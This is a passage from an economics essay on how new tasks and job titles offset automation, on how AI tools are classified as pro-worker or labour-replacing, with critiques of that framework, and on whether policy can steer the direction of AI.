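These estimates measure reinstatement as a rise in the labour share that prices cannot explain, without direct observation of new tasks. Other economists have tried to observe new tasks by looking for new kinds of job, following a method that Jeffrey Lin published in 2011. Lin compared successive editions of official lists of job titles and picked out the new titles.

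Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) extended this to 1940–2018 in *New Frontiers*. They used the US Census Bureau's index of about 35,000 occupational titles, which the Bureau uses to sort people's written descriptions of their jobs. When several people describe a job that fits no existing title, Census managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "Mental-health counselor" in 1970, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. Autor and colleagues did not count rewordings of existing titles, such as "Software applications developer", which was added when "Software developer" was already there.

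As the sommelier example suggests, the index records a job when it becomes common, which may be long after someone first did it. Many new titles are also specialised versions of old work. An electrician who installs solar panels needs some new skills, but much of the job is ordinary electrical work.

By this method, roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that were not in the index in 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers. These are estimates, because the Census Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues followed Lin in assuming that a new title has as many workers as an old one, so if 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they count 5% of its workers as having new jobs.

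Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) have since tested that assumption in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, using confidential survey data in which people describe their own jobs. They matched each person to a job title and found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 were in jobs that had appeared since 1970. Lin's method would have put the share at about one in three. The gap most likely arises because a new title starts with few workers and gains them gradually. The figure of 60% is therefore probably too high as well, although the error should shrink as titles age. The 18.3% figure may be somewhat low, because Autor and colleagues treat weak matches as old work.

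The direct count also offers evidence on whether new work has slowed down. In 1950, 7.2% of workers were in jobs that had appeared in the previous two decades, or about 3.6% per decade. The recent figure is 18.3% over five decades, or about 3.7% per decade. A steady flow of new work would contrast with the fall in reinstatement that Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate, but Autor and colleagues warn against inferring one from these similar averages, because employment in new jobs does not grow linearly. Many of the recent titles have had 30 or 40 years to attract workers, while none in the 1950 count had more than 20. If jobs mostly grow with age, equal averages could hide a slower arrival of new work.

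Counting new job titles is also different from measuring reinstatement. The Census Bureau seldom removes old titles from its index, so the index cannot show how much work has disappeared. Large numbers of people can move into new jobs while labour's share of income falls, as has happened in the United States. The same economists put the fall in the American labour share at about 6 percentage points, or 10%, between 2000 and 2020.

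### Who got the new work

Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, and a large part of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. After 1980, it shifted toward low-paid and high-paid jobs. Autor and colleagues find that, for people with a college education, new professional jobs fully made up for the decline in new middle-paid work. For people with a high-school education or less, the replacements were mostly low-paid jobs in personal and health services, with a small increase in professional work.

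Direct counts of workers in new jobs show the same pattern. In 1950, more than four in ten of these workers were in production or clerical occupations, while in recent data more than four in ten are in professional or managerial ones. Within the same detailed occupation, industry and county, people with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely than high-school graduates to be in new work. Younger people and city dwellers are also more likely to be in new work. In Robohub's article, Acemoglu describes the period since the 1980s as a "double whammy" for low-skill workers, who lost tasks to machines while new tasks appeared more slowly and went to other workers.

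A single offset ratio doesn't show which workers lose tasks and which gain them. Even at a ratio of one, where reinstatement fully offsets displacement, a displaced machinist would benefit little if the new tasks went to database administrators.

New work pays about 17% more than other work, mostly because new jobs are common in well-paid occupations. Among similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, Autor and colleagues find a premium of 1.8%, or 3.8% in jobs linked to new technology. They attribute this premium to scarce expertise, although unmeasured differences between workers could explain some of it.

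The premium is larger in newer jobs. Titles from 2000–2018 pay about 5% more than comparable old work, those from 1980–2000 about 1.6% more, and those from the 1970s slightly less. Autor and colleagues take this as a sign that the premium fades as more people learn the skills, though they cannot tell whether falling demand for the skills is the cause instead. Recent new jobs could also have been better to begin with, but the pattern is the same for jobs with and without a link to technology, which makes fading more likely. Whatever causes the fading, keeping the premium up would take a continuing supply of new tasks.

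### Inventions that create work and inventions that remove it

In *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues tried to distinguish inventions that create new work from those that remove it, using the text of all American utility patents from 1920 to 2018. They compared each patent with every occupation's list of job titles, which they took to represent what the occupation produces, and with an official description of the tasks its workers perform. A patent similar to the job titles counts as augmenting the occupation, and a patent similar to the tasks counts as automating it.

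A 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails, for example, augments the occupation that includes nail technicians. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine automates the work of mail handlers. The same patent can do both, sometimes for different workers. One for securing data augments computer scientists and automates some of the work of office-machine operators. Augmenting inventions improve or extend what an occupation offers, so they are closer to the task model's new tasks than to what the model calls "labour-augmenting" technology.

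Occupations with 10% more augmenting patents gained new job titles about 2% faster over a decade. Automating patents made no clear difference once Autor and colleagues controlled for augmenting patents. This is a fairly demanding comparison, since occupations with many patents of one kind tend to have many of the other.

Autor and colleagues use job titles both to identify augmenting patents and to measure new work, which could by itself produce a correlation between the two. When they removed each decade's new titles before matching the patents, they got similar results. A booming occupation could also attract inventors and new specialties at the same time, without either causing the other. To address this, they used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier, meaning patents that differed from earlier ones and resembled many later ones. An occupation's exposure to these breakthroughs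 predicts its later patents, but its current boom can hardly have caused the breakthroughs.

On these estimates, 10% more augmenting patents raised an occupation's employment by about 0.36% over a decade, and 10% more automating patents lowered it by about 0.42%. The wage bill, adjusted for changes in the kind of worker employed, rose by 0.44% with augmenting patents and fell by 0.39% with automating ones. These results, which cover services as well as manufacturing, are the best evidence so far that it matters for workers whether inventions augment or automate their work.

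The effects also seem to have become less favourable. The gain in employment from 10% more augmenting patents fell from about 0.52% per decade before 1980 to 0.28% after, while the loss from the same increase in automating patents rose from 0.28% to 0.51%. These estimates are too imprecise to establish a change alone, especially for the earlier period, but simpler regressions that leave out the breakthrough patents show the same change more clearly. Autor and colleagues say their measures are too new to support definite conclusions about acceleration, but the pattern fits what Acemoglu and Restrepo found in the labour shares.

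The patent results cannot replace the decomposition, however, because they compare occupations within the same industry. If augmenting patents draw workers into engineering from other jobs, employment in engineering rises by more than employment in the whole economy. The estimates also leave out the gains to everyone else from cheaper production. They show which occupations gain and lose relative to others, so adding them up would not give an offset ratio.

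Besides invention, shifts in demand and government investment affect how much new work appears. Autor and colleagues found that new titles emerged more slowly in occupations exposed to competition from Chinese imports, and faster in occupations where changes in the population's age structure raised demand. The 2026 paper studies large factories that the US government paid for during the Second World War to supply the military. By 1950, the share of workers in new jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties that received a plant than in similar counties that did not, though there had been no such difference in 1940. Nearly all of the extra new work was in jobs linked to technology, and people who already lived in those counties in 1940 were more likely to move into new work.

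Augmenting patents mainly predict new job titles in technical occupations such as electrical engineering and systems analysis, while demand shifts from demographic change better explain the new titles among waiters, housekeepers and practical nurses. Much of the new work since 1980 for workers without a degree has therefore come from changes in what people wanted to buy, and a policy that only redirected inventors would not have produced it.

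## What makes an AI tool complement workers

Anyone who wants to steer AI has to judge tools while they are new, before their effects on workers are known. Whether a tool "complements workers" is too loose a test, because people use the phrase for three different things. A tool can make workers faster at tasks they already do, let less expert workers do tasks that used to need an expert, or create tasks that nobody did before. All three can raise output, but in the task model only new tasks reliably raise the pay of the people who do them. In *Tasks At Work*, Acemoglu, Fredric Kong and Restrepo therefore advise against using "augmenting technology" as a catchphrase for everything that works with labour.

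Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". They argue that expertise pays well only if valuable work requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep traffic apart, but guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days, whereas a controller needs years of study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

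### The five categories

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories, and most of their examples come from electrical work. Labour-augmenting technologies make workers better at their existing tasks, as when an electrician replaces a hand tool with an electric cable stripper. Capital-augmenting technologies improve the machines already used for a task, as when a lighter and faster stripper replaces the old one. A robot that installs cables is an example of automation. Ethernet, fibre optics and lighting that responds to people in the room created new tasks, because they made wiring more complex and electricians had to learn to plan, install and maintain it.

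Expertise-levelling technologies open existing tasks to people who lacked the training for them. Measuring a patient's blood oxygen used to take one person to draw the blood, a lab technician to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can do it alone.

| Category | Example | Productivity | Value of expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
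|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper | Up | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Faster cable stripper | Up | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Cable-installing robot | Up | Down | Down | No |
| New task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics | Up | Up | Up | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling | Pulse oximeter | Up | Up for entrants, may fall for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |

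All five categories raise productivity, so a productivity gain doesn't show which category a tool belongs to. Acemoglu and colleagues call only new-task creation unambiguously pro-worker, meaning that it creates only winners. The other categories can still be good for society, a point Acemoglu and colleagues make specifically about automation.

The table's result for better machines is consistent with the basic model, in which they always raise labour demand. The table covers particular groups of workers, while the model's result is for labour as a whole. If the price of cable installation falls by more than output rises, cable installers earn less, even though labour as a whole gains.

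Which task a machine takes over also matters. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but resisted AI, including in their 2023 strike. Both technologies automate part of the work, but word processors save time on typing and editing, while AI threatens to replace the storytelling skill that studios pay writers for.

The categories overlap, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge. The pulse oximeter automates the analysis that a lab technician used to do, which opens the rest of the work to someone new. Many levelling tools probably work like this, with a machine doing the part that required expertise. Levelling then differs from automation largely in how much expertise the remaining work needs.

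### Sorting the three aircraft tools

The Automator, an imaginary tool for aircraft mechanics, is meant to make maintenance so easy that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. It counts as automation even though people would still turn the screws, because it replaces the mechanic's scarce knowledge with a cheap substitute. Airlines would have no reason to keep paying for that knowledge. Some workers would still benefit. Pilots and cabin crew would spend less time grounded, and people in lower-paid work could become technicians without years of training.

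The Assistant belongs to several categories at once. It speeds up diagnosis (labour-augmenting), completes the paperwork (automation), helps junior mechanics do jobs that airlines usually give to senior ones (levelling), and lets mechanics work on rare faults they couldn't handle before (new tasks). Acemoglu and colleagues consider it close to pro-worker, but they accept that experienced mechanics might face more competition. The balance of these effects depends on the airline, which could use the tool to give its mechanics harder work or to replace senior staff with cheaper juniors.

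Liftoff is the only one of the three tools that Acemoglu and colleagues call unequivocally pro-worker. Its trainees compete with almost nobody, because by assumption hardly anyone services spacecraft yet. That will change as the first trainees become incumbents, and to them a "Liftoff II" that trains newcomers faster would be a levelling tool. Acemoglu and colleagues are less worried about this, because they think most people dislike competition and no technology can change that. But the same software can still move from one category to another just because an occupation has filled up.

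### Faster work and more work

Suppose that a tool does nothing except speed up mechanics, who now complete 25% more inspections an hour. Each inspection needs 1/1.25, or 80%, of the labour it did before. If the price falls in step, it also drops to 80% of its old level, and airlines buy more inspections. With a demand elasticity of ε, the quantity rises by a factor of 1.25^ε. Dividing by the gain in productivity gives:

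Labour needed, relative to before = 1.25^(ε − 1)

The work needs about 11% less labour at an elasticity of 0.5, the same amount at exactly one, and about 12% more at 1.5. Airlines inspect aircraft according to safety rules and hours flown, so they probably would not buy many more inspections if the price fell. Demand may respond much more in other kinds of work. Timothy Taylor, who runs an academic economics journal, gives a small example on his blog, Conversable Economist. When the internet saved him the walk to the library stacks, he began to check many more of the articles his authors cited.

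The calculation assumes that labour is the only cost and that hourly pay stays the same. If wages are 60% of the cost of an inspection, and the other costs per inspection do not change, the price falls by only 12%. At an elasticity of 1.5, the airline needs about 3% less labour, rather than 12% more. The break-even elasticity rises from one to about 1.75. A tool that speeds up only part of a job, or whose savings go to profit, is therefore less likely to create work than the simple formula implies.

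Pay can adjust instead of employment. If labour is again the only cost and every mechanic stays in the occupation, inspections increase by 25% and the price must fall until airlines buy them all. This multiplies pay by 1.25^(1 − 1/ε), so pay falls by 20% at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by about 8% at 1.5.

### The condition for labour as a whole

The outlook is better when the calculation covers all workers. In the model, labour-augmenting change is an increase in A_L, labour's general productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that with fixed amounts of labour and capital, a 1% increase in A_L changes the wage by this percentage:

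1 − (1 − s_L)/σ

The wage therefore rises if the elasticity of substitution, σ, exceeds one minus the labour share. With a labour share of 60% and σ at 0.8, output rises by 0.6% and the labour share falls by 0.1%, so the wage and the wage bill rise by 0.5%. At that labour share, the wage rises for any σ above 0.4. Most estimates of σ are between 0.5 and 1, so the condition usually holds, although at 0.5 the wage gain is only 0.2%.

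The two conditions involve different elasticities. In the mechanics' example, the demand elasticity measures how much more customers buy of one service when its price falls. For labour as a whole, σ measures how readily producers substitute between labour and capital. Customers may want only a limited number of inspections, but an economy that produces more also has more income to spend, and workers who leave one occupation can find jobs in another. Demand elasticities for particular products affect total labour demand only through the composition effect.

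The two cases can be connected in the one-sector model with fixed amounts of labour and capital. Suppose only one group of workers becomes more productive and groups cannot take over each other's tasks. If the group earns a share s of total income, its wage rises only if σ is greater than 1 − s. For all workers together, s is the labour share, which gives the condition above. For aircraft mechanics, s is close to zero, so σ would have to exceed one, as the demand elasticity did in the calculation for inspections. With σ at 0.8, a tool that speeds up everyone raises wages, but a tool that speeds up only mechanics lowers theirs.

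*Tasks At Work* has a similar result for groups of workers. When tasks are complements, which its authors regard as the realistic case, labour-augmenting technology mostly benefits workers whose own productivity has not risen. If technology makes mechanics faster, for example, pilots benefit because their own tasks become relatively scarce and the price of those tasks rises.

### Why new tasks are different

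New tasks let a group of workers spread its hours over more kinds of work instead of producing ever more of the same thing at a falling price. In *Tasks At Work*, the wage of a group that receives new tasks always rises.

The claim that new tasks create only winners does not always hold. In the simplest version of that model, where groups do not compete for tasks, a group that gets no new tasks gains only if output grows by a larger percentage than the total number of tasks. If the new tasks are barely worth doing, average wages hardly change, so the workers who get them gain at the expense of everyone else. New tasks can therefore be so-so as well. The labour share still rises, but paying companies to invent human tasks of little value would mostly redistribute pay among workers.

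Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo also compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, gender, age, race and place of birth, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wage fell 12% relative to other groups and its hours worked per person fell 8.2%. When a group gained 10% more new tasks, its relative wage rose 8.5% and its hours rose 26%. Together, automation and new tasks accounted for 67% to 84% of the changes in wages between groups. Measures of technology that simply makes skilled workers more productive explained at most a few percentage points.

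These comparisons leave out any gains that all groups shared and cover the period before generative AI. Even so, they are good evidence that moving tasks between people and machines has affected relative pay much more than making people faster has.

### Spreading expertise or keeping it scarce

The economist Joshua Gans finds a paradox in the definition of pro-worker technology, which requires a tool both to expand what workers can do and to make their expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives a capability to more people makes that expertise less scarce. Gans thinks a normal person would count labour-augmenting tools, expertise-levelling tools and new tasks as good for workers, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues classify only new tasks as clearly pro-worker.

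Gans's main counterexample is his own job, teaching. Teachers help people without skills acquire some, so education makes expertise more equal. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, and universal schooling ended their advantage. Gans does not recall anyone objecting that schooling was bad for workers. He adds that total pay could still fall when expertise spreads, just as an industry's total profits are lower under competition than under monopoly.

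Suppose, for example, that 100 mechanics earn $80,000 each, and a tool lets 50 people who earn $40,000 in other jobs do the same work equally well. If labour is the only cost and the demand elasticity is one, airlines still spend $8 million, now divided among 150 people who earn about $53,000 each. The newcomers' pay rises by a third and the original mechanics' pay falls by a third. The group's combined pay falls from $10 million to $8 million, while airlines get 50% more maintenance for the same money. If pay in other jobs does not change, the demand elasticity would have to be above about 2.2 for the group's combined pay to rise.

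The paradox does not apply to every tool. Liftoff expands what mechanics can do in a field where demand is growing and few people have the skill, so at first it can also raise their pay. Calling levelling tools such as education "ambiguous" means that some workers lose, as scribes did, not that the tools should be opposed. Gans is right, however, that "pro-worker" is a misleading name for a category that would exclude schools.

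A more serious problem is that the definition concerns the value of workers' expertise rather than their total pay, which is what matters for labour demand. Ride-hailing apps made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets unnecessary, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not count the apps as pro-worker. Yet by their figures, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while drivers' average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average. On those numbers, drivers' total earnings more than doubled relative to average earnings in the economy. (Their main text puts employment growth at only about 60%, which does not match these counts but would still imply a rise of about 30% in relative total earnings.) Many drivers gave up other work, so the gain to the whole economy was smaller. Still, a policy that favoured only tools that fit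 the definition could reject some that raise the wage bill.

Gans also doubts that anyone can tell the categories apart in advance. One proposed pro-worker tool would analyse pupils' difficulties and suggest lesson plans and groupings to the teacher. Acemoglu and colleagues, who are helping to develop it, expect teachers to need new expertise and think schools might want to hire more teachers. Gans replies that the tool could let more people teach effectively, which would make it a levelling tool. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post that takes up his critique, adds that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of decisions by businesses and entrepreneurs.

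### Whether the effect belongs to the tool

Karthik Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, arguing that the effect of AI on labour is "a property of the economy, not of AI". The technology itself may expand what workers can do, but whether their expertise becomes more valuable depends on how demand responds.

He gives three examples. Fertiliser makes farms more productive without automating their tasks, but people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers. Cash machines took over part of a bank teller's work, but they increased the demand for bank branches, which helped teller employment. The iPhone did not imitate tellers, but it made mobile banking possible, so customers needed branches less and teller employment fell.

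Fertiliser, like the aircraft inspections, is a case of low demand elasticity, and Acemoglu and colleagues already class such tools as ambiguous. Cash machines are also consistent with the task model, in which automation can raise labour demand. Mobile banking is harder to classify. Tadepalli says that the iPhone "certainly meets" the definition of a pro-worker technology, and it did create new tasks for people such as app developers. But a banking app also performs transactions that tellers used to handle, so to a teller it looks much like automation.

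Either way, his examples show that a technology can raise demand for one group of workers and destroy it for another, and that the second group may work in an industry the technology's designers never thought about. He concludes that nobody can certify a tool as worker-friendly without knowing how it will change the way the economy is organised. He is more sympathetic to policies that change the incentives to automate, but sees them as redistribution rather than a way to make a different kind of AI.

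The best reply to Tadepalli's objection is that a category can be informative without settling the outcome. The comparison of 500 groups suggests that workers who gain new tasks tend to do better than workers who lose tasks to machines, even though demand can reverse the result in particular cases. The objection is also weaker for the economy as a whole than for a single occupation, since the economy-wide labour share depends on how many tasks people keep as well as on which products customers buy.

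Acemoglu and colleagues also concede much of his point. They write that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a vision of how to use existing and emerging ones. Two of their examples show how much a tool's effect on workers depends on how it is used.

The first is More Like This, a search tool for patent examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners used to search earlier patents with keywords and filters, and could spend a whole day sifting through thousands of documents for one application. More Like This finds documents similar to one the examiner has already marked as relevant, and takes seconds where the old software took hours. By June 2024, almost 80% of examiners had used at least one of the office's AI search features.

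Acemoglu and colleagues give a "tentative" yes to the question of whether the tool is pro-worker. It creates new tasks if examiners can now make deeper comparisons that were not feasible before, but it may simply save labour if they only do their existing tasks faster. Tadepalli presents this as an admission that the answer depends on whether the office hires fewer examiners. Acemoglu and colleagues actually distinguish between new tasks and speed, but he is right that staffing matters. If examiners became 25% faster overall, and applications and the depth of each examination stayed the same, the office would need 20% fewer of them. With the same software, it could instead keep them all and examine each application more thoroughly.

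The second example is a pair of apps for low-paid workers. A start-up developed Empowerment Companion with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. The app turns cleaners' work orders into prompts for each worker, recommends products and techniques for stubborn stains, and uses computer vision to check the finished job. Amazon uses the other app, Amazon Flex, to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the apps differ little technologically, and write that the difference is "intention rather than technology". They see Companion as supporting workers' autonomy and Flex as controlling workers. They also admit that they cannot tell whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Companion as Amazon uses Flex.

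This concession weakens the case for any policy that approves tools by their design. If an employer can turn a pro-worker app into a monitoring system without changing much of the software, a grant to its developer does very little to protect workers. The concession matters less for policies aimed at how employers use AI. Acemoglu has kept using the term "pro-worker AI" despite the early criticism, and again called for redirecting technology toward it in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (2026).

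### Classifying a tool before anyone uses it

Even the people who devised the five categories do not apply them consistently. One of their real-world examples of pro-worker AI is a chatbot that converts speech to text and back for food couriers in China with impaired hearing, who struggle to phone customers without it. It closed the gap in customer reviews between them and other couriers. But delivering food is not a new task, and the chatbot helps a group of people do work that others already did, so it looks more like levelling. *Tasks At Work*, which Acemoglu also co-wrote, gives a similar technology, aids for workers with impaired sight, as a possible example of labour-augmenting change.

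The same problem arises with an assistant that Schneider Electric built for electricians and engineers. It reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues also say it created new tasks, because its users can take on assignments they couldn't do before. But they distinguish tasks that are new to a particular worker from tasks that nobody did before, and more expert engineers may already have been doing these assignments. They have no data on how the tool affected wages.

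Before a tool goes on sale, developers can check which tasks it performs alone, how much training its users need, and whether anyone already does the work it supports. Researchers have also rated occupations by how many of their tasks language models could affect. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating labour forecasts as a machine-learning problem, notes that such ratings measure potential rather than realised exposure. It proposes combining forecasts of what AI will be able to do with models of how it spreads and how companies reorganise around it. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) likewise cautions that exposure measures do not show whether a firm will adopt a technology, assign a given task to it, or cut a job.

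Another possibility is to test people and AI together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes benchmarks that measure the "synergy" between them, which could give developers a reason to build better assistants. Such tests would be useful because some combinations of people and AI perform worse than either does alone. A high score would show that a person still adds something to the result, but not how many people an employer needs. More Like This could score well whether the patent office used it to examine applications more thoroughly or to cut staff.

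Any result would also go out of date. The Assistant complements mechanics as long as its diagnoses need their judgement, but an update could remove that need and bring the tool closer to the Automator. A classification made before deployment is therefore a forecast, and someone has to check it against what employers do. A trial of the patent tool could show within months whether examiners make comparisons they never made before, but only the office's later budgets and hiring would show whether it keeps paying for them.

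## Whether incentives and policy can change the direction of AI

Employers decide how to use AI tools, and developers build what employers will pay for, so steering has to change what both find profitable. The simpler versions of the task model treat automation and the creation of new tasks as given. The full version lets inventors choose between them, so it can help explain when the economy corrects itself.

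### How inventors choose in the model

The economy has a fixed number of scientists. A scientist who works on automation automates κ_I tasks a year, and one who works on new tasks creates κ_N of them, so each κ (kappa) measures how easy that kind of invention is. With S_I scientists on automation and S_N on new tasks:

Yearly change in I = κ_I × S_I

Yearly change in N = κ_N × S_N

The range of tasks done by people, n = N − I, stays the same size when automation and the creation of new tasks advance at the same pace. In this case, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call balanced growth, people keep losing old tasks and gaining new ones, and the labour share stays steady.

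Scientists go where they earn more. Their pay depends on V_I, the value of automating one more task, and V_N, the value of creating one more new task. V_I reflects how much a firm saves by replacing a person with a machine. V_N reflects how much it saves by having a person do the new task instead of having a machine do the old one. In balance, both kinds of work pay the same:

κ_I × V_I = κ_N × V_N

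If a chance run of automation reduces the range of tasks people do, the next task up for automation is one that people do relatively well, so a machine saves less and the return on automation, V_I, falls. The return on new tasks, V_N, also falls in the long run, because automation eventually raises wages and makes people more expensive to employ in new tasks. The economy corrects itself only if V_I falls by more than V_N, which happens when automation is easy enough to invent relative to new tasks. Scientists then move to inventing new tasks, and employment and the labour share return to where they started.

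The outcome is worse for workers if automation becomes permanently easier to invent. The same forces still work, but they now lead to a balance with a shorter human part, lower employment and a lower labour share. Productivity growth can even slow down on the way, if the new tasks that scientists abandon would have added more to output than the automation they turn to. (If capital is cheap enough relative to labour, there may be no such balance, and machines end up doing everything.)

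General-purpose AI looks more like the permanent case, since one system can automate many tasks. It may also help people invent new products and services, so its effect depends on the ratio between the two κs. Acemoglu and Restrepo give no values for either.

Self-correction also depends on who profits from an invention. Acemoglu and Restrepo first assume that inventors must compensate the owner of the technology they replace, so inventors earn only the value of the improvement. In an extension, inventors owe the previous owner nothing and respond to total revenue instead. Automation then makes further automation more attractive, because new tasks replace automated ones less often. The economy can reach a stable balance between people and machines only if newer tasks are sufficiently harder to automate than older ones. This extension seems closer to the software business, where a company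 that makes a rival's product obsolete usually owes it nothing. General-purpose AI may also be narrowing the difference in how hard new and old tasks are to automate.

### What self-correction means for steering

The same forces also work against steering, because new tasks raise wages and higher wages make automation more attractive again. New tasks extend the range of tasks that people do, so the next task to be automated is one they do less well, and replacing them in it saves more.

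Suppose the economy is in balance when people do 60% of tasks. For each percentage point above that, the return on automation rises by 4% and the return on new tasks by 1%. A one-off programme creates enough new tasks to raise the human share to 65%. Automation now pays 20% more than before and new tasks only 5% more, so scientists switch to automation until the share is back at 60%. A permanent 10% subsidy to inventors of new tasks would instead move the balance to about 63%.

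If AI made automation permanently 10% easier to invent, the balance would fall to about 57%, and restoring it would take a permanent 10% subsidy for new tasks. The percentages are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them. A temporary programme can help workers for some years, but steering can keep the labour share up permanently only if it lasts as long as the pull toward automation and is about as strong.

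Acemoglu now puts less faith in self-correction. In *Not All Is Well with AI*, a World Bank presentation, Acemoglu (2026) writes that there is "no automatic market correction mechanism" toward shared prosperity. His evidence is the British Industrial Revolution, when real wages stagnated or fell from about 1750 and workers' conditions improved only from the 1830s. He credits the improvement to political reform, labour organisation and a redirection of technology. This doesn't quite contradict the model, which never implied that the balance would be fast or fair. But the history doesn't settle whether markets self-correct, because a very slow self-correction would also produce eighty years of poor wages followed by a recovery.

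### Whether invention responds to prices and research funding

Both self-correction and steering require inventors to respond to incentives. The most recent evidence comes from a 2026 paper by Acemoglu, Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott, which the economics blogger Noah Smith describes and criticises. They find that countries and American regions with lower birth rates had more labour-saving patents. The countries also had faster growth in GDP per working-age adult, and the regions had faster wage growth. They conclude that technology responded to the scarcity of young workers.

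Smith is not persuaded. The growth result across countries loses its statistical significance with controls for things like initial education and urbanisation. The wage result across American regions holds up better, but talented people and knowledge industries moved to coastal cities that had also had low birth rates. Such sorting could explain both the wage result and the patents in those regions. The paper is therefore moderate evidence that expensive labour encourages labour-saving invention. If it is right, the direction of technology can change, but a steering programme that raised wages would encourage the same kind of invention, which would undo the programme's effect.

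Research funding may matter more than prices. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021) examined American manufacturing industries, linked by what they buy from each other and by how their patents cite each other. More available knowledge led to more innovation and to market growth, but growing demand did not drive innovation. This result favours research grants over incentives that work through demand. However, the resulting technological change was not neutral between labour and capital, so a government that funds more research might also need other policies to deal with the effects on workers.

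Acemoglu and Restrepo ended their theoretical paper by calling for evidence on how the incentives for automation and new tasks respond to policies and to the cost of labour and capital. These studies are relevant, but neither estimates how much research a given tax or grant would move from automation to new tasks, which is the number anyone designing a steering policy would need most.

### Why markets may automate too much

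Widespread automation is not necessarily excessive. To show that it is, economists need to explain why private profit and the benefit to society diverge, and they have proposed several reasons.

The clearest reason firms may automate too much is that many workers earn more than their opportunity cost, the value of what they would otherwise do. Suppose an airline pays a mechanic $40 an hour, the mechanic's time would be worth $30 in its next-best use, and a machine can do the work for $35. The airline saves $5 an hour by automating, but the economy as a whole loses $5, because it spends $35 to free up an hour worth $30. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation always raises overall welfare when the labour market works perfectly, but it can lower welfare when wages exceed opportunity cost. New tasks are then more valuable, because they also expand employment that was too low.

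Economists call the premium a rent. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Acemoglu and Restrepo (2026), who found that firms aim automation at tasks with high rents, which lowers workers' earnings. A firm could even choose a technology that lowers total output, if the owners' share rises enough to leave them better off. Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest, but do not show, that companies in conflict with a union may automate to weaken it.

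Taxes can have a similar effect. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo for the claim that the American tax code taxes hiring people much more heavily than investing in algorithms. If taxes add 25% to the cost of labour and 5% to the cost of software, a task that costs $100 in wages costs the firm $125, while $110 worth of software costs it $115.50. The firm buys the software, even though it uses more resources than the worker would. At these rates, software can cost up to 19% more than a worker before tax and still be cheaper after tax.

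The argument about developers is plausible but has less evidence behind it. Large technology companies make money by selling software to other large companies, which often want to cut costs. Acemoglu adds that these developers lack expertise in other people's trades, and that there is no good market for the specialised data that pro-worker tools need. Start-ups often hope to sell their technology to the same big companies. As evidence of concentration, he reports that seven companies account for 60% of the NASDAQ. He also uses data from the research group Epoch AI to argue that big companies dominate AI research, because 57% of it comes from industry alone and 12% from academia alone. These figures show who has power over AI's direction, but they don't show that the direction is wrong.

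Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A developer with that goal has little reason to design for a human partner, and a company that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to invest in worker tools that would soon be obsolete. Forgoing that investment would be a mistake if AGI is far off, as Acemoglu and colleagues believed in February 2026, but sensible if it is close. Fast progress since then has made their view harder to rely on.

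Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has authoritative estimates of how much AI work goes into automation, and they call their own evidence anecdotal. They write in one version of their abstract that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, but in the working-paper version only that these failures "may lead to" it. By contrast, the AI company Anthropic classified 52% of the tasks in its usage data as augmenting people, up from 47% in 2025. But this figure measures how people interact with a chatbot, and it is weak evidence of whether their employers will need more or fewer workers.

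Overall, the evidence for rents and taxes is better than the evidence for business models and ideology. Rents and taxes are also easier to act on, because an economist can identify which price is wrong.

### Steering or redistribution

Even if markets worked well, a government might want to steer AI because it cares about who gets the gains. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have worked out when this is worthwhile. In slides from 2022, Korinek and Stiglitz split the effect of a new technology on wages into two parts:

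F_ℓA = F_ℓ × (F_A / F) + F̄_ℓA

F is total output, A is the technology, and F_ℓ is the wage of each kind of labour (or the return on capital). F_A/F is the proportional rise in output, so the first term is what each group would gain if everyone's income rose by the same percentage. The second term is redistribution between groups, so it sums to zero across them. A technology is labour-saving if the second term is negative and large enough to make the wage fall.

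A government that could redistribute income at no cost would choose the technology with the highest output and share the proceeds. Korinek and Stiglitz consider a planner who cannot redistribute and can influence incomes only by choosing the technology. Most governments can redistribute some income, but at a cost.

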